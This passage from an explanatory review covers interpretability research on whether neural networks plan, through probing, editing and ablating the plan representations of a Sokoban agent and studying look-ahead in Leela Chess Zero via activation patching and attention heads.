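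Edits tended to fail when they would leave a box stuck against a wall, so the researchers also calculated a "best-case" rate. For each situation, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box in an obvious way. This raised the success rate from 49.3% to 82.5% for boxes and from 7.1% to 20.7% for the agent. But three independent attempts at the average rates would succeed at least once 87% of the time for boxes and 20% for the agent, so the best-case rates are not much stronger evidence than the averages.

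The 7.1% for the agent's direction and the 98.8% in Agent-Shortcut levels come from different kinds of edit. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a direction at the agent's own square without marking any other route as "never", while Bush and colleagues found that their Agent-Shortcut edits worked much less well without the "never" vectors. In simple test levels, Taufeeque's team also found that box directions guided the agent more effectively than agent directions when several paths were available. This makes sense because the routes of the boxes in Sokoban largely determine where the agent has to go.

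The edits also had to be repeated to keep working. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a roundabout route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. In most cases, it abandoned a poor plan once the edits ended. The network may detect that a better plan exists, or it may only rebuild its plan from the board and from squares the researchers did not edit. Bush and colleagues also repeated their edits, so neither experiment shows that a single change can install a lasting plan.

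Edits of this kind depend on whatever direction the probe learns. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later read a DRC agent's planned moves directly from single channels of the network's state, which are a more precise target for edits.

### When the plans appear in training

If the network uses these representations to plan, they should develop at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. The probes' performance correlated strongly with this count in all three layers. The copies whose decoded plans improved most during the thinking steps also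 tended to gain the most from them.

This evidence supports the editing results but could not replace them, because many abilities improve together early in training. The benefit from thinking steps can also change later for other reasons. Taufeeque and colleagues trained an agent for about 2 billion steps, and most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million. After 200 million, the benefit stopped growing on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the agent had learned better heuristics for when to pause on medium levels, which would make forced thinking steps less helpful.

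### Other agents and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated the experiments on three other Sokoban networks. One had a single recurrent layer that ran nine times per move. It solved 84.9% of new levels and gained only 0.8% on medium levels from thinking steps, yet the Agent-Shortcut edits were very successful, and the Box-Shortcut edits clearly beat random vectors. Another had nine layers that each ran once per move. Its probes for box push direction were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to the box's route worked far better in layer 6. Layer 8 may contain a copy of the plan that no longer affects where boxes go.

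The third was a ResNet, a network without recurrence that starts afresh at every move. Edits to its first layer worked well, even though probes were more accurate in later layers. This suggests that the network begins forming a plan early and refines it from layer to layer, but Bush and colleagues call the evidence preliminary in slides for a conference talk. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four to get these results for both the ResNet and the nine-layer network.

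The evidence from outside Sokoban is weaker. In Mini PacMan, an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The researchers found little sign that this agent represents agent approach direction, the concept used in Sokoban, but after some experimentation they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They report only probing results for this game, so it remains unknown whether changing those representations would change the agent's path.

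In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested how easily AI research agents could independently reach the findings of the original Sokoban study. Chung also worked on that study. Du and Chung gave teams of agents, built on current language models, the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the paper and blocked web access. They divided the original study into 11 findings, of which the teams recovered an average of 8.33 across three runs. The teams could usually decode representations similar to the original ones, but had more trouble using them to change the network's behavior.

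## What happens when the Sokoban network's own plan channels are edited?

A probe combines whatever numbers help it predict the agent's moves, so its direction may miss the ones the network uses. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the individual numbers that hold a DRC agent's plan and the weights that build it. They could then directly edit both the plan and the process that produces it.

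### One map of the board for each direction

Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. In a *path channel*, strong activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. For example, a box-right channel marks the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels mark squares with strongly negative numbers instead of positive ones.

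Each layer's state has two parts, the cell state c and the output h, with

h = o · tanh(c)

where o is a gate, a set of numbers that the layer recomputes at every tick to control what passes through, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Bush and colleagues edited c, while the path channels are channels of h. The two look similar, but the network depends on h far more. When Taufeeque's team replaced c with its average value at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by about 21%. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels at all.

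The researchers labeled the channels by inspecting them, then checked the labels with a regression. It predicted each channel's activity from five features of the current board, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, and twelve features of the agent's later behavior. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activity, compared with 21% when the regression used only the five board features. For agent channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. The channels therefore carry a good deal of information about future moves that the board features don't capture.

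Their list has 20 channels for box moves, 18 for agent moves and 29 that combine several directions. Another 8 mainly mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The network has several channels per direction partly to represent moves at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. For example, the agent may be going to push a box right from a square soon, and push another box down from the same square much later. The short-term box-right channel marks the first push and suppresses the short-term box-down channel there, while a long-term channel holds the downward push. Once the first push is over, the suppression ends and the downward push moves into the short-term channel. Bush and colleagues had found a plan organized by place, with little sign of time. The two sets of channels add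 a rough order of events, though no known part of the network represents a specific step number, such as the fifth move.

### From a box's route to the agent's next step

To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the network copies activity from box-down channels into agent-down channels, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then extend their own routes, which connect the agent to the square where it has to start pushing.

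The result is a route across the board, but the network has to output a single move. Four channels, one per direction, pick out the part of the route at the agent's current square. The network takes the highest value in each of these channels and spreads it across every square of another channel, where its final layers read the move. After the move, the board shows the agent, and perhaps a box, in new positions. Weights that detect these positions cancel the activity for the step just taken, which removes that step from the plan.

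### Does the network need what it has stored?

The researchers tested this by removing what chosen channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could compute for them within a single move. Doing this to 59 planning channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of the planning channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, so removing stored plans was about four times as harmful as removing other stored information from the same number of channels.

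These figures are percentage drops relative to the original network's solve rate, not percentage points. The paper lists the edit to h that left no levels solved as a 100% drop, although the intact network does not solve every level. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the trained network solves 76.6% of medium levels. From that baseline, the network would solve about 32% of levels without the stored contents of the 59 channels, 45% without those of the random 37, and 69% without those of the other channels.

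The figure of 59 matches the total of the 20 box channels, the 29 combined channels and 10 of the agent channels. The remaining 8 agent channels, which select the next move, seem to be among the 37 "other" channels. The network must work out its next move afresh each time, which would explain why wiping these channels' old contents does little damage. The ablation shows that the network relies on plans carried over from earlier moves, but it is weaker evidence about which channels the network needs within a single move.

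### Why the channels steer better than the probes

Ablation can show only that the agent needed the plan. To test whether changing the plan changes the move, Taufeeque's team edited the channels on 10,000 transitions (steps from one board position to the next) and counted how often the agent's behavior changed as intended. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those from the 2024 probe edits.

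| What the edit changes | Path channels | Probes, best case | Probes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.3 | 82.5 | 49.3 |
| Agent directions | 53.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Both | 88.1 | not tested | not tested |

The paper compares its channel edits with the best-case probe rates, which allow three attempts in each situation. If the channel edits did not also get three attempts, the comparison favors the probes. The channel edits still succeed slightly more often than the probe edits at steering boxes, and more than twice as often at steering the agent.

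Low accuracy does not explain the probes' failure. In 2024 the agent-direction probe had an F1 score of 72.3 and the box-direction probe 86.4, but their effects on behavior differed much more than these scores did. A probe can predict well from a copy of the plan that the rest of the network never uses, because its training does not favor activations that affect behavior.

Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation in 2024 was that they had edited only one square, while the surrounding squares still held the old plan. The path channels suggest a further problem, because many of them are displaced, so the number at one position refers to a nearby square. One agent-up channel in the second layer is off by two squares along one axis and one along the other. A probe that reads all the numbers at a single position therefore mixes information about several squares, and an edit along its direction writes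 to several squares. An experimenter who knows each channel's displacement can write the move at the position where the network reads it.

The results for agent directions are probably also weak because the network keeps copying box routes into the agent channels, so an edit to the agent's route has to compete with the unedited plan for the boxes. This fits the table, where adding agent channels to an edit of the box channels raised success by less than 2 percentage points.

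### Growing a route from both ends

The path channels hold the plan, and the network builds it using the weights between those channels. These weights are grouped into kernels, 3 by 3 grids of numbers used to compute a square's value in one channel from the nearby squares in another. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board, so each kernel acts as a general rule about how a plan may grow.

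The process starts with kernels that detect boxes and targets on the board. The box kernels activate short stretches of route leading away from each box, and the target kernels activate stretches leading up to each target. For example, a target activates the box-right channel at squares to its left, because a box pushed right from there would reach the target.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these stretches. Let R(x, y) be the activity of a box-right channel and D(x, y) that of a box-down channel, with x increasing to the right. Leaving out the gates, forward extension works roughly like this:

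R(x+1, y) ← R(x+1, y) + w · R(x, y)

D(x+1, y) ← D(x+1, y) + v · R(x, y)

A box pushed right from column x lands in column x+1. From there the agent can push it right again (the first line) or down (the second line). The weight w is larger than v, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets.

These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, or world model. It covers the movement of one box or of the agent but does not forecast the whole board.

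If the account is right, strengthening the weights that carry a plan forward should help the network plan over longer distances. The team tested this on boards larger than the 10 by 10 grids (including walls) used in training. The network's last layers accept only 10 by 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action. The 2024 study had already shown that, with this change, the network could solve many larger levels but failed on a simple zigzag corridor once the board reached 16 by 16, however much thinking time it had.

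On a 40 by 40 level, the activity in the box channels faded as the route grew, and the network could not extend the route beyond 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain h by 1.2. The activity then faded less, and the network solved the 40 by 40 level and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

A rough calculation shows why such a small change could matter. Suppose a route keeps 80% of its strength with each square. After 15 squares, only 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the retained share to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. A factor of 1.4 would raise it to 112%, and activity would grow without limit. The real network has gates that limit this growth, but its behavior was qualitatively similar. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere changed chaotically from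 step to step.

The experiment is good evidence that fading plans caused the failures, but weaker evidence about the role of particular kernels, because the edit strengthened many connections at once. When the researchers scaled only the kernels of the path channels, the method worked less well, so other weights must also help maintain a plan.

### Backing out of a dead end

Extension kernels alone would push routes through walls and past targets. The network prevents this by adding negative contributions from walls, targets and squares next to boxes to the path channels. These contributions cancel the activity that would otherwise spill into those squares.

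The same values let the network remove a route it has already started. The extension kernels run both ways along a route, so they carry negative activity as readily as positive. A negative value at a blocked end weakens the square before it, which weakens the one before that, until the failed stretch is gone. If the route passed a junction, the alternative branch that had been too weak to develop can now grow.

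Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network backed out of a dead end in a 20 by 20 level. A route growing backward from the target continued straight at a junction, because straight extension is stronger than turning. It hit a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Negative activity then spread back toward the junction, and the route switched to the other branch, eventually joining the one growing from the box. To test whether the negative values caused the switch, the researchers replaced each value at the second wall with its absolute value, making the activity there positive. The network then no longer backed out, and its plan went through the wall.

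They repeated the edit on transitions from 512 levels, choosing cases in which a planned square had lost more than half its activity in one step and a neighboring square had just been negative. Making the neighbor positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers say the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also help to choose between routes and to avoid trapping boxes. Since they selected cases that already fit the pattern, the percentages don't measure what share of all abandoned routes the mechanism accounts for, but the results do show that it operates in many levels besides the one built to display it.

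### Two equal routes on a small grid

A route can also disappear because a competing route suppresses it. At any one square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and soon only the strongest stays active. The researchers call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It doesn't apply to long-term channels, so the network can store a later push without a conflict.

In an invented example, a box is in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 area, the target is in the bottom right corner, and a wall is in the middle. Open floor surrounds the area, so the agent can reach any side of the box. The box has two shortest routes to the target, each taking four pushes.

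| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: down 0.60, right 0.55 | right | down |
| Row 2 | down | wall | down |
| Row 3 | right | right | target |

Routes grow down and right from the box, and backward from the target along the bottom row and the right-hand column. They meet in the other two corners, and both routes are complete. The only square where they disagree is the one under the box. Say that at each update a direction doubles its own activity and loses the activity of its rival, with values kept between 0 and 1:

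d ← 2d − r and r ← 2r − d

Each step computes the new d and r from the old values of both. The first step gives d = 0.65 and r = 0.50, the second 0.80 and 0.35, and the third 1 and 0. An initial lead of 0.05 was enough to bring d to 1 and r to 0. Without the first push of the route through the top row, the agent will take the box down.

One edit adds 0.10 to the right channel at the box's square before the competition starts. This reverses the lead that "down" had, and three updates later "right" is at 1 and "down" is at 0. A small edit can therefore redirect the agent when two routes are close, but overriding a clearly better route would take a larger edit. A second edit cuts the connections between the two channels. Each channel then only doubles its own activity, so both reach 1 and neither direction wins.

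Taufeeque's team carried out the second edit on a real level with two equally good routes. In the intact network, both routes began with similar activity, and the slightly stronger one won within the first two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the edited network as unable to select a plan. This is a good test because removing the proposed mechanism produces the specific failure expected, but the result comes from a single level built for the purpose.

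### What makes one route stronger than another?

A planning program normally picks a route by giving each one a value, such as its expected reward. This agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so short routes should have higher values, and the agent usually does take the shortest one. But the network extends routes at a limited speed, so a short route will normally connect a box to its target first. Observation alone therefore can't show whether the network chooses short routes because it values them more or only because it finds them sooner.

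The researchers distinguished between the two possibilities by writing two unfinished routes into the network's starting state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. Both then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activity, and the network chose it and deleted the other. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected to the target. At least in this level, the network's preference for short routes was a by-product of how it builds them.

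In 2024 the same group concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing several plans. They had found no representation of how good each plan was, and the network did not need more thinking time on levels where a standard search program examined more positions. The later paper argues that activity in the path channels both marks the route and acts as its score. Obstacles lower the score, the kernels spread the change along the route, and the competition favors the route with the higher score.

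The slides call this "sort of a value function", and the "sort of" is fair because the score reflects whether a route can be completed but omits the step penalty included in the training reward. The network also compares directions square by square, and neither the two-route level nor the backtracking tests show it comparing complete solutions for all four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal.

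### How much of the network this explains

The detailed account covers only one network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that it holds for other DRC agents of the same size trained on Sokoban in the same way, because agents trained by other teams perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking time. But they can't prove it, and networks with a different design may have learned something else.

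This description of the network is simpler than its actual weights. The extension kernels show a clear pattern when the researchers average them over many channels, but most of the individual kernels connecting box-down channels don't match it. The researchers say the 21 unlabeled channels seem to matter little, but the labels on the others can be too simple. For example, one channel in the group that marks targets and other objects also carries information about where the agent will go, and ablating it changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

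Some of the network's behavior has no explanation yet. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to walk less, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, also sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is better.

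## Does Leela Chess Zero depend on its representations of future moves?

The Sokoban agents process the same board many times and carry their plans from one move to the next. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, plays a harder game, and its network processes each position only once. Its developers trained it to win at chess, while many networks in this field exist only for research. Jenner and colleagues found that in many difficult puzzles, the network depends on information about a move it will make two turns later. When they damaged this information, the network often stopped favoring the right move. It is less certain whether the network compares several lines of play, as search requires.

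### One pass over 64 squares

The full Leela engine combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and uses the network to decide which ones to explore further. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off to study what the network had learned to do by itself. The 15-layer network has 109 million parameters, about the size of the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its two outputs are the policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A bot that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

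Each square's vector contains 768 numbers. The policy head scores a move from square s to square t as

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

where it computes a(s) from the final vector at the starting square and b(t) from the final vector at the square where the piece lands, the target square. If the network also keeps information about later moves on the squares they involve, as Jenner and colleagues guessed, look-ahead becomes testable. An experimenter can edit one square at a time and see whether the squares of later moves matter more than the rest.

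The released network takes earlier positions from the game as input, along with the current one, which would have made altered boards hard to construct. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it to use only the current position, and this version played as well as the original.

### Puzzles that defeat a weaker network

A strong player can choose many chess moves by rule of thumb, so the researchers looked for positions where such rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and includes a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They number the moves in this line consecutively, so the first and third are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply.

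Jenner and colleagues gave these puzzles to a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if this weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weaker network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one predictable continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In a post about the project, they report that their early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, and became clearer once they removed the puzzles the weaker network could solve.

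The researchers also needed a second board for activation patching. A random position would differ from the first in so many ways that patching almost any part of the network would matter. They instead generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a change only if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
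- The weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, which would take it from 10% to about 8.3%.
- Leela's value head did not rate the new position as much better for the player, since this usually meant that some other move had become extremely good.

From the remaining changes, they picked the one that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least. The resulting "corrupted" board differs from the original in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but barely affects the weaker network's. Activations that carry this detail should therefore be part of whatever Leela does better, which could be look-ahead but could also be recognizing more patterns.

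### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues illustrate, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where it checks the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. The first target square is therefore g6 and the third is h4. The corrupted board differs from the original at h6, which lies between h4 and the king. With that square blocked, the rook no longer gives check from h4, so the knight sacrifice doesn't lead to checkmate.

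The researchers copied activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 lowered the knight move's score the most, because information from h6 had not yet reached other squares. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, although the rook had not yet moved there and h4 looks the same on both boards. In the late layers, it was g6, where the policy head reads its score for the knight move.

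The same sequence appears in the averages over all 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 90% to about 58%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 90% to about 84%. This is a demanding comparison because it sets a single square chosen in advance against the most damaging of 61. Patching had similar effects on the value head's estimate of winning.

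### How a later move reaches an earlier one

For the rook's checkmate to influence the choice of the knight move, information at h4 has to get to g6. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between positions. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes a grid of 64 × 64 weights, and square i receives

output(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j)

where v(j) is what square j has to offer, A(i, j) is the weight that square i gives it, and the sum runs over all 64 squares. The weight A(g6, h4) therefore controls how much g6 receives from h4 through that head.

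When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one connecting the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting only that weight to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights for each position.

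In most puzzles, however, cutting the connection had an effect of less than 1.5. The network may not need the information there, or it may have other ways to send it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports such duplication in BT4, a newer Leela network. In the position studied, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three attention features in different layers carried information about this protection from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three reduced the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution reduced it to 0.7%. Because this does more than remove the information, it shows how strongly the features can influence the move, not how much the network needs them.

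Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that work out what a later move would achieve. They found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If a later move would put a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could carry that information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack along its row and column. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and cut every connection leading out of the move's target square, except the one back to the piece's starting square. The network could then still represent the move but would have more trouble tracing its consequences. They used only puzzles that continue past the third move, because those have more consequences to trace.

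The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting connections out of a random square, or out of the same square in heads for other pieces, had little effect. The effect therefore depended on both the square and the piece, as expected if the network analyzes that particular future move. The heads probably also have simpler uses, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other.

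### Reading the third move

The link between the two target squares also suggested a design for a probe. Given the first move's target t₁, it scores every square y as a candidate for the third move's target:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁))

Here h is the vector at a square, and U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. Applied after layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of puzzles it had not been trained on. The probe has about 49,000 weights, many more than the Sokoban probes, so it might have learned some chess itself. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it picked the right square only 15% of the time.

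The probe's direction has not been useful for editing, though. Jenner explained on a podcast about risks from AI that subtracting it from the activations often harms the network's play, but that random changes do similar harm (Filan 2024, episode *38.3*). The causal evidence comes from the patching and attention experiments, which don't use the probe.

### Five and seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated these tests on longer lines with the same fine-tuned network. It used the original puzzles for the third and fifth moves, and another 2,200 for the seventh, which is the player's fourth move because both players' turns are counted. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh's had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better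 than one trained on a random network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted the puzzles by whether successive moves land on the same square. If the letters A, B and C stand for different target squares, the results for three consecutive moves (player, opponent, player) follow a rough order:

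| Target squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece with which the opponent just replied | Weakest |

The order holds for the third and fifth moves but only partly for the seventh. L12H12 tends to respond to the same arrangements whether they occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and in some puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first. This suggests that the network can reuse some of the same mechanisms for different distances into the future. There are exceptions, such as one kind of five-move puzzle in which L12H12 carries information from the third move's square, although Cruz's rule predicts the fifth.

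L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more when it does not. In three-move puzzles with all different squares, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 is therefore only part of the mechanism, and Leela may have several methods for different tactical situations.

### When two moves look equally good

Both the patching results and the probe concern a single line of play. In the post, Jenner points out that a network could examine one promising line and play some safe move if that line failed, which would be look-ahead without search.

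Cruz tested whether Leela also represents the alternatives. The test required positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and where each move led to a different predictable continuation (lines A and B). Only about 600 of 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. Cruz altered the boards to make both moves worse, then patched the squares of one line at a time. Damaging the target square of line B's third move often raised the odds of line A's first move, and vice versa.

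Part of this result is automatic, because move probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives A 50%, B 40% and all other moves 10%. Lowering B's score by 1 multiplies its weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, which leaves 0.50 for A out of a new total of 0.75. The probability of A rises to 67% even though A's score has not changed. Damage to a square used only later in line B also made B's first move less likely. This finding is more informative, because it shows that the network was using information about the continuations of both moves, at least in the puzzles where the effect appeared. Cruz divided the puzzles into types and reported results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

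The network seems to develop the two lines largely in parallel. In Cruz's main set of two-line puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no clear sign of exchange between lines. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4 when they compared the 100 most influential features for each of its two most probable moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of each 100. The overlap was only 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. The network may therefore compare moves mainly at the end, when the policy head turns their scores into probabilities.

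An unpublished experiment that Jenner described to Filan avoids the problem of probabilities adding up to 1 by using the value head. In a few positions the team set up, either of two first moves would start a winning attack. Interfering with one move left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the separate effects would suggest, as if one available attack were enough for the network to evaluate the position as won. This is better evidence that Leela combines information from several lines, but the team never developed the experiment into a systematic test.

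### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long?

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that the experiments cannot distinguish look-ahead from what the commenter called multi-move pattern recognition. Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, White controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. Further training would add exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 or a black knight that guards h4. Such a rule uses information about h4, so patching h4 would disable it too. The network might even compute that information at h4 and then send it to g6. On this view, the two would differ on combinations the network has never seen. Look-ahead could reveal that a new kind of defense stops the mate, while a learned pattern would have to include that exception already.

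Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between a rule and an algorithm. A rule could apply only to these exact squares, to any rook checkmate on the h-file, to any rook checkmate, or to blocked attacks in general, and the more general it is, the more it resembles an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms across many kinds of position.

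Cruz's results offer support for both true planning and sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 handles similar arrangements at different distances, which is easier to explain if the network reuses a general procedure. But the strong dependence on captures and checkmates is what one would expect from a collection of specialized patterns. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle which interpretation is correct.

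The reader also suggested a retraining test. A developer could remove one tactical theme from the examples that teach a network to recognize forced checkmates, but keep it in the examples that teach it to choose moves. A network that looks ahead could still recognize these checkmates by following its own good moves to the end of the line. Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear, because the two outputs share most of the network. For a narrow theme, what the network learned about choosing moves would probably carry over to recognizing mates whether or not it looked ahead.

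### Installing a future move

The patching experiments do more than erase information. The activations from the corrupted board encode that the rook's check at h4 will fail, and the network responds by giving up the sacrifice that depends on it. But the researchers predicted only that the right move would lose probability. By the standards of section 2, this is disruption at a predicted place. It is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result, in which writing a later step into the agent's path led it to make a different, better push before that step.

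A comparable chess experiment would insert a different third move and check whether Leela switched to the first move that prepares for it. Jenner told Filan that such an experiment would be valuable but that the team had no such results.

Lin and colleagues come closer with an edit that inserts false information. In their queen checkmate position, the black rook on f7 cannot defend the pawn on h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. One attention feature marks the squares that an opposing rook covers along its row, so it is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied the feature's activity from g7 to h7, as if the rook covered both squares. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, a drop of about 1.37 in log odds. Several later features related to a queen attack on h7 switched off, but one that marks squares where the queen could give checkmate lost only 31.5% of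 its activity.

The network's response fit the specific meaning of this edit. However, the edit concerns a single position and changes a fact about the current board. Whether a rook defends h7 affects the result of the very next move, so the network could use that fact without representing any of its own later moves.

### Sacrifices, replies and ordinary positions

The selection of puzzles also limits what the results show. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent accepts a sacrifice, compared with 47% in the original Lichess set. When Jenner and colleagues analyzed the other 17% of the filtered puzzles separately, the effects were generally much weaker. In L12H12, the single connection from the third move's target mattered less than the head's 4,095 other connections combined, a reversal of the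 earlier result. The researchers suggest that some of the components they found may specialize in sacrifices, which fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 has its strongest effect when the opponent captures the piece that just moved.

Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had little effect when that square differed from the first move's target, even though a player who looks ahead has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may need little computation to find it. Hiding the opponent's best reply also may not make the first move look any worse. For example, if the network no longer represented Black's ability to capture the knight on g6, that loss would not lower its evaluation of moving the knight there.

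Cruz found that the network represents the opponent's replies. In five-move puzzles with different target squares, probes identified both replies with high accuracy, but patching their representations had no strong direct effect. The network may use these representations indirectly, perhaps when working out the player's next move, but the probe results don't show that it does. The evidence for Leela's look-ahead is therefore weakest for the opponent's moves.

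Jenner told Filan that some of the selected puzzles show no effect. The team examined several of these and could explain most of them, but Jenner conceded that the explanations might not convince a skeptical reader. The mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Jenner guesses that Leela always does some look-ahead but can often find the right move with heuristics alone.

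The researchers kept only the puzzles Leela solves because, when it fails, it might have been following any of many wrong lines, and an experimenter doesn't know which squares to patch. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) avoided this problem by studying puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output, and found similar signs of look-ahead in them.

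## Can a network hold a working plan and act against it?

Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of puzzles in which Leela's network ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but outputs a different one. In many of them, look-ahead affects the choice of move but does not determine it.

### Reading a move preference from each layer

Sandmann's team read the network's preference after a given layer by setting the outputs of all later attention units and MLPs to zero. They kept the later layers' rescaling steps and passed the vectors for all 64 squares to the policy head, which converts them into move probabilities. The method is a version of the *logit lens*, a technique from language model research, and requires no extra training. Other researchers have trained decoders to predict a network's final output from its middle layers, but that training penalizes the disagreements Sandmann's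 team wanted to find.

The policy head learned to read only the last layer's vectors, so its readings from earlier layers might have been meaningless. As a check, the researchers entered each layer's preferences in a chess tournament as a separate player. Ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2268. (The count starts at 0, so layer 14 is the last of the 15.)

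In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. The network gives these probabilities to the capture and to a quiet retreat of the queen:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
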